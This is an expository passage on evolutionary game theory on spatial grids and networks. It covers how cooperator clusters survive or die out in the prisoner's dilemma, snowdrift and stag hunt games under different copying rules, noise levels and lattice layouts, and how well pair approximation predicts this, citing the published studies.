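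A three-by-three block works the same way, with its middle cell as the hub. But a defector beside a block can touch three cooperators and score 3T, while a defector beside an isolated star touches one leaf and scores T. The star therefore survives up to T = 8 and the block only up to T = 8/3. Neither grows at high T. Most of the survivors on the network were single stars, and most of the rest were pairs of linked hubs with 14 leaves per pair.

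Stars are easier to destroy before they are complete. A hub with m cooperating neighbours scores m. A defector next to it with q cooperating neighbours, including the hub, scores qT and joins the star only if m is greater than qT. In a half-and-half start, a defector has four cooperating neighbours on average. With four, it scores 5.6 at T = 1.4, so only a hub with at least six cooperating neighbours can convert it.

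Cooperation on the network therefore declines at a much lower T than on the grid. The share of cooperators on the network is about 0.92 up to T = 1.10 but only 0.19 at T = 1.45, where the grid still has 0.88. At high T, the network has more cooperators than the grid. Its share at T = 1.80 is about 0.004, roughly eighty times the grid's.

Roca and colleagues compared grids with random networks over a wide range of S and T, also from half-and-half starts. Under copy-the-best, the grid gave clearly more cooperation than a random network with the same number of links only when players had six or eight neighbours. On those grids, 2/5 and 3/7 of the pairs of a player's neighbours, respectively, are also neighbours of each other, forming triangles with the player. The four-neighbour grid has no such triangles, and its results resembled those on a random network with four links per player. When they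 redirected 1% of the links of the eight-neighbour grid at random, the outcome hardly changed, which suggests that the triangles matter more than a perfectly regular layout.

Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, found that on random networks with four links per node, the share of cooperators jumps at T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, as it does on the four-neighbour grid. Between these values, however, the random network settles down, while the grid keeps fluctuating.

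### A threshold line for each shape

Aydogmus used small shapes to try to predict where a random mixture on the four-neighbour grid becomes unstable. The test compares two copies of the same random grid that initially differ in a few cells. If one round of copy-the-best increases the number of differing cells on average, the grid is unstable in the short run. If the copies still differ after many rounds, the chaos lasts.

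For each of eight shapes, Aydogmus set the score of a chosen cooperator equal to that of a chosen defector, which gives a straight line in the plane of S and T. The table shows five of these lines for R = 1 and P = 0, with the starting shares of cooperators at which each forms part of the boundary of short-run instability.

| Shape | Scores compared | Line | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector among cooperators | 4T and 3 + S | S = 4T − 3 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
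| Pair of cooperators among defectors | 1 + 3S and T | S = (T − 1)/3 | 0.2 |
| Alternating stripes | 2 + 2S and 2T | S = T − 1 | 0.2 |
| Cooperator protruding from a border | 3 + S and 2T | S = 2T − 3 | 0.5 |
| Fully surrounded cooperator near a defector | 4 and 3T | T = 4/3 | 0.5 |

The boundary moves with the starting share because different shapes are common at different shares. With 20% cooperators, most cooperators are alone or in tiny groups. With 80%, the typical irregularity is a lone defector. At 50%, many shapes occur together, and the boundary consists of pieces of five lines.

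A hand calculation confirms some of the lines, including the one for the pair, and changes the meaning of others. A defector beside an isolated pair touches one of its members, and none of the defector's other neighbours scores more than T, so the defector becomes a cooperator exactly when 1 + 3S is greater than T. When T is above 1, this requires a positive S, as in the snowdrift game.

The line for the lone defector marks a weaker condition than Aydogmus describes, because a player also looks at neighbours outside the pair. In a uniform field of cooperators, a lone defector persists if 4T is greater than 3 + S, but it spreads only if 4T is greater than 4, that is, if T is above 1. In a stag hunt with T = 0.8 and S = −0.5, for example, the defector scores 3.2 and the cooperators around it score 2.5, so the defector does not switch. Those cooperators do not switch either, because each also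 touches a cooperator that scores 4. The line still makes sense as a boundary, since a single changed cell is repaired on one side of it and remains on the other. With 80% cooperators the field isn't uniform, so some defectors can also spread below T = 1.

The last line of the table gives the right value but the wrong reason. A cooperator that scores 4 is surrounded by other cooperators, so it has no defector to copy. The value depends instead on a border cooperator that touches both the surrounded cooperator and a defector with three cooperating neighbours. If T is above 4/3, the border cooperator copies the defector, and the surrounded one is exposed a round later.

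The starting share mattered much less for lasting chaos. The lines for the pair, the protruding cooperator and the surrounded cooperator bounded the chaotic region at all three shares. Clusters keep forming and breaking up, so shapes that are rare at the start appear later anyway. For example, from a 20% start with S = 0 and T between 4/3 and 3/2, small differences shrink in the first round, but the chaos lasts.

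These lines also leave little room for chaos in the prisoner's dilemma on this grid. With S below zero, lasting chaos requires T above 4/3 and S above 2T − 3. In the game with a benefit and a cost, S equals 1 − T, so the second condition becomes T below 4/3. No cost ratio r meets both conditions, and the lines meet only at r = 1/4. A cost of cooperating therefore removes the chaotic range here, as it does on the eight-neighbour grid.

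### How many cooperators the start needs

Where borders freeze, the final share of cooperators depends on the starting share. Durán and Mulet solved a simple case exactly, in which every player has two neighbours, so that the players form a chain. For T between 1 and 2, a run of three cooperators survives because its middle member scores 2, but a run of two disappears. A defector alone between two cooperators scores 2T and takes both of them in the first round. After that no defector is alone, and the remaining runs of three or more last forever. If p is the starting share of cooperators, the final share is

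p³(3 − 2p)(1 − p + p²)².

A starting share of 50% ends at 14%, and a starting share of 90% ends at 72%. When p is small, the formula is close to 3p³, which is the contribution of isolated runs of exactly three. On random networks with five or more links, however, the researchers found that the starting share hardly affected the outcome.

On the four-neighbour grid, cooperators need a large majority at the start if they are to form one connected territory. Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated the T-only game with copy-the-best, updating one random cell at a time on grids of up to 1,600 × 1,600 cells. They looked for a connected cluster of cooperators whose size grows in proportion to the grid. The starting share above which one forms depends on T:

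- For T between 1 and 4/3, it is about 0.755.
- For T between 3/2 and 2, it is about 0.955.
- For T between 4/3 and 3/2, no share below 1 is enough, because a single defector eventually breaks the cooperators up into many small clusters.
- For T above 2, a single defector leads to the extinction of the cooperators.

Near the threshold of 0.755, cooperators still end up with more than half of the cells, but below it those cells form separate clusters. The game causes much of this separation, since a purely random mixture with a cooperator share of about 0.593 already contains a connected cluster of cooperators that spans this grid.

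One defector does more damage at T = 1.4 than at T = 1.7, and the scores along a line of defectors one cell wide suggest why. Each defector in the line touches two cooperators and scores 2T, while the cooperators beside it score 3. When T is above 3/2, the line holds. It does not widen, because 2T is still less than 4, the most a cooperator can score, so the pattern can freeze. When T is below 3/2, the cooperators break through the line. The defectors at the broken ends then touch three cooperators and score 3T, which is more than 4 when T is above 4/3, so they spread again.

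On the eight-neighbour grid, the starting mixture also hardly matters in one range of T. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports simulations with a million cells in which the final share of cooperators did not depend on their starting share at T = 1.65, where both strategies can advance, but did at T = 1.35. The results also varied much more from run to run when cooperators were rare at the start. Compact groups become scarce quickly as the starting share falls. The chance that a given three-by-three square is full of cooperators is 1 in 512 when they start at 50%, but about 1 in 2 million at 20%. At 20%, a grid of 10,000 cells would contain such a square in only about one start out of 200.

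## A patch of cooperators among defectors when copying is left to chance

Kaleidoscopes appear only when all cells change at the same moment. Individuals in real populations don't all change at once, and in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance tested what happens when cells don't either. They started Nowak and May's model, self-play included, with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. Synchronous updating produced a kaleidoscope. When they kept the copy-the-best rule but let only one random cell change at a time, every player was a defector within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from every start with at least one defector. Some cooperation survived if players acted on out-of-date scores, and more survived with longer delays.

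In *More Spatial Games*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) varied both the timing and the copying rule, and found that cooperators and defectors could still coexist when copying was random.

Both sides were right, but for different values of the payoff T. Huberman and Glance's paper gives no value for T, but with self-play the kaleidoscope requires T between 9/5 and 2. Szabó and Tőke report that other researchers also found that leaving copying to chance eliminates cooperators in this range, whereas at lower T the spatial arrangement can let them survive.

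The scores along a straight border explain the collapse when T is above 9/5. With self-play, a border cooperator scores 6 and the defector facing it scores 3T, which is less, so any of the border defectors may switch. If one does, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and score 4T, while the cooperators next to them score at most 7. When T is above 7/4, these defectors keep defecting, and the new cooperator switches back to defecting when its turn comes. Cooperators therefore stop advancing along a long straight border. Defectors can still advance at corners and dents, where they touch five cooperators and, when T is above 9/5, outscore every cooperator.

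Without self-play, the corresponding limit is 8/5. Nowak shows a three-by-three block of cooperators invading a field of defectors at T = 1.59, just below this limit, when one cell changes at a time. At this T, a new row of cooperators can't start in the middle of a long side, for the reason above. It can start near a corner, where the next defector along touches only three cooperators and scores 4.77, less than the 6 scored by a cooperator beside it.

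### Patches of 9, 25 and 225 cooperators

Copying can also be random. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, a player copies a better neighbour with a probability proportional to the gain. On the eight-neighbour grid, in the game with a benefit b and a cost c, every invasion by a square patch of cooperators failed when r was above about 0.15, well below the 1/4 at which a straight side stops advancing under copy-the-best. The results held when Fu and colleagues switched to the Fermi rule.

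When r is below the threshold of 0.15, the outcome depends on patch size. Fu and colleagues simulated patches of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15 cells a thousand times each on a 125 × 125 grid. Cooperators always reached the edge of the grid at low r, but patch size mattered more as r approached the threshold. For large patches, success was almost certain up to the threshold and impossible beyond it. In the snowdrift game, patch size made no difference.

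Chance can work against the smallest patch, a three-by-three block of cooperators. When b = 1 and c = 0.14, close to the threshold, a defector's score is the number of its cooperating neighbours, and a cooperator's score is that number minus 1.12. The corner cooperators score 1.88 and touch defectors that score 3, so they may switch. Each of the 16 defectors around the block touches a cooperator that scores more than it does, so these defectors may switch too. Adding up the copying probabilities gives a 69% chance that a defector switches first and a 31% chance that a corner cooperator does.

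The defectors most likely to switch are those that share a side with a corner cell of the block. If one switches, it sticks out from the block, scores only 0.88 and raises the score of the defector beside it from 3 to 4. The chance that the next change is also a gain for the cooperators then drops to 55%, so a small patch can lose its good starting odds by growing unevenly.

At r = 0.14, Fu and colleagues estimated that cooperators need a cluster of about 60 to survive. They based this on the average size of the clusters that remained after a 15 × 15 patch had spread and settled, with large clusters counting for more. The estimate therefore describes the clusters that survive, and a smaller starting patch can still succeed if it grows by luck. One published run at r = 0.14 started from 25 cooperators and reached the edge of the grid.

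The clusters that survive are also compact. At least 75% of their cooperators' neighbours cooperate. The average share is 56% in a 3 × 3 block, 72% in a 5 × 5 block and 90% in a 15 × 15 block, so the two smaller patches start below the level that surviving clusters maintain.

Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008) found in *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation* that a successful invasion has two stages. In the first, cooperators and defectors quickly settle into a local balance. The number of cooperators rises very slowly, but their arrangement changes a great deal. In the second, the arrangement hardly changes and the mixed region expands. Its edge advances at a constant speed, so its area and the number of cooperators in it grow in proportion to the square of time. Growth stops when the region reaches the edges of the grid. The share of cooperators inside the expanding region is already a good estimate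 of their final share on the whole grid.

The cost ratio determines what the region looks like:

- For r below 0.06, cooperators form one connected cluster with strands of defectors inside it.
- For r above 0.06, defectors split the cluster into many compact pieces.
- Cooperators hold more than half of the cells up to about r = 0.1, and their share then drops quickly to zero at 0.15. The number of separate clusters is highest just before they disappear.

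### How a straight edge lets defectors in

Near the extinction threshold, defectors enter EvoLudo's broad stripe of cooperators once its edges become ragged, and clusters of cooperators break off. These clusters then grow or shrink by chance. Growing clusters often split in two, while shrinking ones usually disappear because their members have fewer cooperating neighbours to support them.

The first step outwards by the cooperators already creates an opening for defectors. At b = 1 and c = 0.14, cooperators on a straight border score 3.88 and the defectors facing them score 3. Players copy only those who score more, so no cooperator on the border can switch. Once one border defector becomes a cooperator, the defector next to it touches four cooperators and scores 4. That defector also touches a border cooperator, two cells along from the newcomer, that still scores 3.88 and can now turn defector.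 The opening exists when 4b is greater than 5b − 8c, that is, when r is above 1/8.

The value 1/8 also appears in a different model. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) simulated a public goods game in which each cooperator contributes 1 to a pool, the pool is multiplied by m, and all nine players in the neighbourhood share it equally. On the eight-neighbour grid, this is equivalent to the game with a benefit and a cost at r = (9/m − 1)/8. With almost no noise, a cluster of cooperators could grow while lines of defectors spread into it when m was between 4.5 and 9, or r between 0 and 1/8.

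Fu and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 is slightly higher, probably because their players rarely copy a neighbour for a small gain. At r = 0.14, the cooperator beside the opening gains only 0.12 by switching, while a defector on a straight border gains 0.88.

### Pair approximation

These thresholds come from simulations. Researchers usually try to calculate them with pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks the share of each type of neighbouring pair instead of every cell. The replicator equation tracks only the share of cooperators, while pair approximation also tracks how often cooperators are next to each other, so it can partly represent clustering.

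Let p(A) be the share of players with strategy A, and p(AB) the share of pairs of neighbours in which the first plays A and the second plays B. On the four-neighbour grid, a player with strategy A considers copying a neighbour with strategy B. The player's other three neighbours have the strategies x, y and z, and the neighbour's other three have u, v and w. Hauert and Szabó give the probability that the pair AB turns into BB as

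Σ f(g) × p(xA) p(yA) p(zA) × p(AB) × p(uB) p(vB) p(wB) / [p(A)³ p(B)³],

where g is B's score minus A's score, f(g) is the probability of copying at that difference, and the sum covers all the strategies that the six other players could have. The ratio p(xA)/p(A) is the chance that a neighbour of an A player has strategy x. Each such ratio therefore fills in one of the unseen neighbours.

The equations then track pairs of neighbours. A defector with n cooperating neighbours adds n pairs of cooperators if it becomes a cooperator, and a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours removes n such pairs if it becomes a defector. Setting the gains equal to the losses gives the predicted long-run shares.

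The formula is approximate because it assumes that a neighbour's strategy depends only on the player it is attached to. This would be accurate on a branching network without loops. On a grid, short loops connect a player's neighbours to each other, and the players in a compact cluster share many of their neighbours.

Hauert and Szabó compared the prediction with simulations on the four-neighbour grid, using the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and payoffs scaled to R = 1. In terms of r = c/b, pair approximation predicts that cooperators survive up to r = 0.225, but in the simulations they died out at 0.0207. The benefit must therefore be about 48 times the cost for cooperators to survive, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 20.

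Pair approximation also gives the same result for every network on which players have four neighbours, but in the simulations cooperators did much better on a random network with four links per player than on the grid. The method is least reliable near the extinction threshold, where distant cells influence one another.

The equations can't represent the shape of a patch either. They describe a starting patch only by the overall share of cooperators and the share of cooperators' neighbours that also cooperate. On the eight-neighbour grid, the second share is 0.72 for a five-by-five square and 0.75 for a long stripe three cells wide. If the overall share of cooperators is the same, the equations treat the two patches almost alike, although the square has four corners and the stripe has practically none.

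When Fu and colleagues started the equations from the values for a 5 × 5 patch, clustering dropped at once, much more abruptly than in the simulations. The equations also did not reproduce the growth in proportion to time squared, because they contain no distances. They correctly predicted that the local balance forms quickly compared with the expansion.

A version that allows for triangles of neighbours was only marginally better, putting the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma too low instead of too high. Following larger groups of cells helps more. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, studied the T-only game on the four-neighbour grid without self-play. As the noise K approaches zero, the highest T at which cooperators survive falls to 1 in simulations, but pair approximation puts it at 2. Equations for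 blocks of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 cells give the correct limit of 1, and the larger blocks are more accurate at other noise levels.

### The extinction threshold

With random copying, cooperators disappear gradually as T rises. Szabó and Tőke simulated the T-only game with self-play and the Fermi rule on grids of up to 1,000 × 1,000 cells. On the four-neighbour grid with K = 0.1, cooperators died out at T = 1.8472. With K = 0.5, cooperators took the whole grid below T = 1.2687, the two strategies coexisted between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and defectors took the whole grid above 1.6644.

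Cooperators can't remove every defector under copy-the-best, but they can when copying is left to chance. A lone defector scores 4T, and eventually a neighbour copies it. The two defectors then score 3T each, while the cooperators around them score 4. If T is below 4/3, one of the two soon becomes a cooperator, possibly the original defector. Small groups of defectors therefore wander around the grid. Some merge when they meet, and others vanish when a defector copies a cooperator that scores less. If groups merge and vanish more often than they split, no defectors remain in the end.

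Near the upper threshold, small colonies of cooperators wander among defectors in the same way. The share of cooperators shrinks as (T* − T)^β, where T* is the threshold and β is close to 0.58. Szabó and Tőke measured values of β between 0.56 and 0.62. With β = 0.58, halving the distance to the threshold reduces the share of cooperators by about a third.

Physicists know this exponent from directed percolation, a family of processes in which something spreads between neighbours, dies out locally and can't reappear once it is gone everywhere. One example is an infection that spreads on a grid while patients recover. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions, not on the details of the rule. Hauert and Szabó found an exponent of 0.57 in the game with a cost. On random networks, the share instead fell in a straight line to zero.

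The threshold does depend on the details. For players who copy a random neighbour on the eight-neighbour grid with self-play, Szabó and Tőke found a threshold below T = 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried. On the same grid, both strategies persist up to T = 2 under copy-the-best with synchronous updating. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were therefore right over a narrower range of T when players copy a random neighbour.

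Close to the threshold, the last colonies can vanish by chance, so a simulation needs a large grid. Hauert and Szabó used up to a million cells there. Fu and colleagues' 125 × 125 grid has about 16,000, so their 0.15 is best treated as approximate.

### Noise and overlapping triangles

On the four-neighbour grid, cooperators benefit from some noise, meaning that players sometimes copy a worse neighbour. Szabó and colleagues mapped the extinction threshold against the noise level K for the T-only game without self-play, with S just below zero. The threshold was highest at about K = 0.32 and fell towards T = 1 as K approached zero or became very large. So at a fixed T slightly above 1, cooperators die out when K is close to zero, survive at intermediate values, and die out again when K is large.

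Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, measured the share of cooperators instead of the threshold. They started 200 × 200 grids with half cooperators and half defectors and averaged over 20 runs. At T = 1.02 and T = 1.045, the share peaked near K = 0.3.

They explain the peak by the difference between average and top scores. Along a border, cooperators score more than defectors on average, but the highest scorers are the few defectors with three cooperating neighbours. With almost no noise, players always copy such a defector when they pick it. With a lot of noise, the cooperators' higher average has no effect. At intermediate noise levels, players copy the top-scoring defectors less reliably, and the cooperators' higher average still has some effect. This fits a finding in *More Spatial Games* that a strategy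 can steadily die out even though its average payoff is higher.

On some other grids, cooperators don't need the noise. Szabó and colleagues compared the four-neighbour grid with two other layouts in which every player also has four neighbours. One is the kagome grid, a pattern of triangles and hexagons in which each player belongs to two triangles that meet only at that player. In the other, players form groups of four who are all neighbours of each other, and each player also has one neighbour in another group.

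On the kagome grid, cooperators survived up to T = 3/2 at zero noise, and adding noise only lowered this threshold. The layout of groups has more triangles than the kagome grid, but it behaved almost exactly like the four-neighbour grid. Triangles in the layout of groups overlap only within each group, while those in the kagome grid are connected across the whole grid.

| Layout | Neighbours | Triangles | Cooperators at zero noise, T above 1 |
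|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four-neighbour | 4 | none | die out |
| Groups of four | 4 | confined to each group | die out |
| Honeycomb | 3 | none | die out |
| Cubic, three-dimensional | 6 | none | die out |
| Kagome | 4 | connected throughout | survive up to T = 3/2 |
| Triangular | 6 | connected throughout | survive |
| Square, eight-neighbour | 8 | connected throughout | survive |

Szabó and colleagues concluded that cooperation without noise needs overlapping triangles that span the whole layout. Only the first, second and fifth rows come from their full set of simulations, and they describe the others as preliminary. Later work supports the two rows for square grids. Wu and Holme found that cooperators survived at very low noise on the eight-neighbour grid but not on the four-neighbour grid. Flores and colleagues found the same contrast at K = 0.001 in a public goods game with a cost.

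The links that form triangles let cooperators at a ragged border support each other. Suppose two cooperators stick out from a straight border with a single defector between them. On the four-neighbour grid, this defector touches three cooperators and scores 3T. The cooperator directly behind it also touches three and scores 3, so it can turn defector when T is above 1. On the eight-neighbour grid, the defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T. The cooperator behind it scores 7, because the two that stick out are now its neighbours as well, so it can turn defector only when T is above 7/5.

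A high threshold does not guarantee a large share of cooperators below it. At K = 0.3 and T = 1.1, Wu and Holme found fewer cooperators on the kagome grid than on the eight-neighbour grid, whose triangles overlap more.

Wu and Holme also found that the level of cooperation depends on the direction of copying. In one version, a randomly chosen player may copy a neighbour; in the other, it may pass its own strategy to the neighbour. On all three grids, cooperators were more common and survived to a higher T when the chosen player did the copying. Without payoffs the two versions would be equivalent, since every player has the same number of neighbours. Wu and Holme attribute the difference to ragged borders, where a defector is more likely to copy a cooperator than a cooperator is to pass its strategy to a defector. Their approximations using groups of four or five cells gave identical results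 for both versions, so even these larger groups do not capture an effect of the border's shape.

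## The snowdrift game: when thin, scattered cooperators do better than compact ones

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive random copying only in compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator earns something from every neighbour, even a defector. The cost ratio of this game is v = c/(2b − c), written as v to distinguish it from r = c/b in the prisoner's dilemma. With R = 1 and P = 0, a defector earns 1 + v from a cooperator, and a cooperator earns 1 − v from a defector.

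Against a single neighbour, a player earns more by playing the opposite strategy than by matching it, v more if the neighbour cooperates and 1 − v more if it defects. On the eight-neighbour grid, a player uses one strategy against all its neighbours, and it earns more by cooperating if fewer than 8(1 − v) of them cooperate.

In the snowdrift game, a cooperating neighbour also raises a defector's score more than a cooperator's. When a neighbour switches from defecting to cooperating, a defector's score rises by 1 + v and a cooperator's by only v. In the prisoner's dilemma, both rise by b. Cooperators in the snowdrift game therefore lose little by staying apart, and doing so keeps nearby defectors' scores low.

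### When a single cooperator can survive

A lone cooperator on the eight-neighbour grid scores 8(1 − v). Each defector around it touches one cooperator and scores 1 + v. The two scores are equal at v = 7/9, or about 0.78, where the cost is 7/8 of the benefit.

At v = 0.7, the cooperator scores 2.4 and its neighbours score 1.7. If players copy only better-scoring neighbours, as in Fu and colleagues' simulations, the cooperator never switches, and any of the eight defectors may copy it. At v = 0.8, the cooperator scores 1.6 and its neighbours score 1.8. No defector copies it, and it has about a 1.4% chance of becoming a defector each time it updates, so it eventually disappears.

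This explains why the size of the starting patch made no difference in the snowdrift runs. Below 7/9, a patch that shrinks to one isolated cooperator can grow again. Above 7/9, even the last cooperator can switch to defecting, and every invasion failed, including those that started from 225 cooperators.

Two adjacent cooperators can do worse than one, because defectors that touch both score 2(1 + v), which is more than each cooperator's 8 − 7v when v is above 2/3. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini, in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, compared the chance that such a defector takes over one of the pair with the chance that the pair converts a defector touching only one of them. Averaging over the two ways cooperators can be adjacent, they found that the pair is more likely to shrink when v is above 46/59, also about 0.78.

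Two cooperators that share a side have four neighbours in common, and by the same calculation their limit is v = 0.75. Two that touch at a corner have only two neighbours in common, and their limit is about 0.81. On a random network with eight links per player, a pair has almost no common neighbours, and Tomassini and colleagues found that it can survive up to v = 7/8.

### How branches form

A straight border favours cooperators at first. A border cooperator scores 8 − 3v and the defector facing it scores 3 + 3v, so cooperators can advance whenever v is below 5/6. At v = 0.7, the cooperator scores 5.9 and the defector 5.1.

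Once one defector has switched, the new cooperator sticks out from the border and scores 4.5. The three defectors in front of it touch no other cooperator and score 1.7 each, so they may copy it. The defectors on either side of it each touch four cooperators and score 6.8, more than any cooperator they touch. The cooperators therefore extend at the tip, while defectors replace those at the base.

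EvoLudo shows this with a broad stripe of cooperators near the extinction threshold. The stripe grows branches, some of which break off, and even single detached cooperators persist. Meanwhile, defectors enter through the stripe's uneven edge and reduce it to a skeleton. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports a similar outcome under the Fermi rule with very little noise, where a central patch of cooperators spread and split into scattered fragments.

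Scattered cooperators can also gain cells faster than a block does. Suppose v = 0.7 and nine cooperators are so far apart that no defector touches two of them. Under the copying rule of Fu and colleagues, these cooperators gain cells at an initial rate of 0.46 per time step and cannot lose any. A three-by-three block gains 0.40 and loses 0.04. The losses occur because its corner cooperators score 4.5 and touch defectors that score 5.1. When v is between about 0.73 and 7/9, the block grows faster at first, although isolated cooperators still cannot be lost.

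Fu and colleagues found these patterns on a 200 × 200 grid, starting from a five-by-five patch:

- For v below 0.35, cooperators form one connected cluster containing isolated specks of defectors.
- For v between 0.35 and 0.7, they form many small, branching clusters.
- At v = 0.7, most clusters consist of one or two cooperators.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the patch first settles into a local balance and then expands steadily, but the number of separate clusters can be more than ten times as high.

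### Measuring the shape of a cluster

Fu and colleagues measure how compact a cluster is by counting links between neighbours. If I is the number of links between cooperators inside the cluster and O is the number of links from its cooperators to defectors, the measure is

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

It ranges from −1, when no cooperator touches another, to 1, when none touches a defector. The table gives its value for four clusters on the eight-neighbour grid.

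| Cluster | I | O | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Row of three | 2 | 20 | −0.67 |
| Three-by-three block | 20 | 32 | 0.11 |
| Five-by-five block | 72 | 56 | 0.44 |

For a whole grid, Fu and colleagues averaged g over all clusters, giving larger clusters more weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average stayed above 0.5 wherever cooperators survived. In the snowdrift game, it fell from nearly 1 at low v to zero at about v = 0.32. At higher v it was negative, which means that cooperators had, on average, more defecting than cooperating neighbours.

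Fu and colleagues describe this as negative assortment, but a negative g does not by itself show that cooperators avoid each other. g equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of cooperators' neighbours that also cooperate. If strategies were placed at random, q would equal the overall share of cooperators, so g would be negative whenever cooperators were in the minority. At v = 0.6, for example, cooperators make up 40% of a well-mixed population, and placing that share at random gives g = −0.2. The prisoner's dilemma values are stronger evidence of clustering, since g stays above 0.5 even when cooperators are rare.

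Thin clusters contain few loops of shared neighbours, so pair approximation predicts g well in the snowdrift game, except near the extinction threshold. It wrongly predicts that cooperators survive at every v.

### Fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − v. In 2004, Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that the share is often lower on a grid. Their players copied a random neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff gain. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) reported in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that the grid raised cooperation only when v was very small. At moderate v it lowered the share of cooperators, and at high v it eliminated them. The result held for synchronous and asynchronous updating and for several neighbourhood sizes.

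In the later simulations by Fu and colleagues, nearly all players cooperated when v was below 0.1. Between 0.1 and the threshold, the share of cooperators was often more than 0.1 below 1 − v. Just above 7/9, no cooperators remained, while a well-mixed population would still have had about 22% cooperators.

Cooperators have a high share at low v because, as in the T-only game, small groups of defectors wander around the grid and die out. Two adjacent defectors score 7(1 + v) each, while the cooperators beside them score at least 8 − 2v, so one of the defectors switches back to cooperating if v is below 1/9. According to Tomassini and colleagues, very few defectors remain.

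Doebeli and Hauert attribute the lower share at higher v to the branching clusters, whose long borders give defectors more cooperators to exploit. An example shows how copying contributes. When v = 0.5, cooperating scores higher than defecting for anyone with fewer than four cooperating neighbours. Suppose a defector touches three cooperators, at three of its corners, and these cooperators touch only defectors. The defector scores 4.5 and would score 5.5 if it cooperated, but it doesn't copy the cooperators because each of them scores only 4. One of them may copy the defector instead, and would then score 0 because it has no cooperating neighbours.

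In a well-mixed population, a cooperator and a defector meet the same mix of players, so any difference between their scores comes from their strategies. On the grid, the defector in the example scores more because of its position. Copying can therefore replace a cooperator with a defector at a place where cooperating gives a higher payoff.

### How the result depends on the copying rule

Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 result seemed to contradict a 1996 finding by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli that a grid often raises cooperation in this game. Roca and colleagues trace the difference to the copying rule, which was copy-the-best in the 1996 model and copying in proportion to the gain in the 2004 model. Tomassini and colleagues note that the 2004 paper had also found more cooperation under copy-the-best, but reported it only in the supplementary material.

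Roca and colleagues also question the explanation based on cluster shape. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour*, a commentary on Hauert and Doebeli's paper, described what they called a perplexing shift from compact to branching clusters at the point where the cost equals the benefit and the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues object that the payoffs change smoothly at this point, so the behaviour of clusters should not change abruptly. It did not in their simulations, as long as the copying rule stayed the same. Fu and colleagues' contrast is compatible with this, because their two sets of payoffs are far apart. Cooperators survived in their prisoner's dilemma only with T below about 1.18 and S just below zero, while their snowdrift payoffs run from T = 1 and S = 1 to T = 2 and S = 0.

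Tomassini and colleagues tested three copying rules on a 50 × 50 eight-neighbour grid. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, by Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, instead has players choose the better reply to their neighbours' current strategies. The table compares the results with the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population.

| Rule | Cooperation compared with 1 − v |
|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour in proportion to the gain | Generally lower; none from about v = 0.8 |
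| Player and neighbours compete in proportion to their scores | Higher at low and medium v, lower at high v |
| Copy-the-best, all cells together | Higher, with abrupt jumps |
| Choose the better reply | Lower at low v, higher at high v; never zero |

Borders stay smooth under copy-the-best with synchronous updating, so a three-by-three block of cooperators grows as a filled square at any v below 5/6. Roca and colleagues found that switching to asynchronous updating changed the results of copy-the-best mainly for snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, which corresponds to v above about 0.7.

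With the better-reply rule, a defector surrounded by defectors starts to cooperate even with no cooperator to copy, so cooperation cannot die out. When v is above 7/8, a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours does. The grid therefore settles into a pattern in which no two cooperators touch and every defector touches at least one cooperator. Sysi-Aho and colleagues calculated that cooperators make up between 1/9 and 1/4 of the players in such patterns, while they make up less than 1/8 of a well-mixed population. At v = 0.2, by contrast, their simulations settled at about 70% cooperators, below the 80% in a well-mixed population.

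Under the better-reply rule, these gains and losses cancel out over the whole range of snowdrift payoffs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, reproduced both the 2004 result and that of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, then averaged over all games with S between 0 and 1 and T between 1 and 2. With this rule, average cooperation was the same on the grid as in a well-mixed population. When players instead copied others with a probability proportional to the payoff gain, average cooperation was lower on the grid.

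Selection strength also matters. Under weak selection, a formula by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Nowak, which Roca and colleagues apply to these games, gives the share of cooperators on random networks. If players have eight links and compare themselves with a random neighbour, the share is 1 − v + (1 − 2v)/6. This is 83% at v = 0.25, where 1 − v is 75%, and 17% at v = 0.75, where 1 − v is 25%. Under death-birth updating, the formula gives a share above 1 − v at every v.

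The 2004 result also concerns players who always cooperate or always defect. Hauert reports that when each player instead cooperates with a certain probability, the grid raises cooperation under asynchronous updating and lowers it under synchronous updating.

Fu and colleagues suggest using cluster shapes to tell which game real organisms, particularly microbes, are playing. Compact patches would indicate a prisoner's dilemma, and thin, branching ones a snowdrift game. But under copy-the-best, cooperators can also grow as compact, filled squares in a snowdrift game, so the test requires some knowledge of how the organisms replace one another.

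## The stag hunt: displacing a strategy that is stable where it stands

Two hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who tries alone has almost no chance. Either can instead hunt hares without help. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) gives each hunter 3 for a shared stag and 0 for trying alone. A hare hunter gets 2 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares and split the catch. The stag hunters are the cooperators, so R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1.

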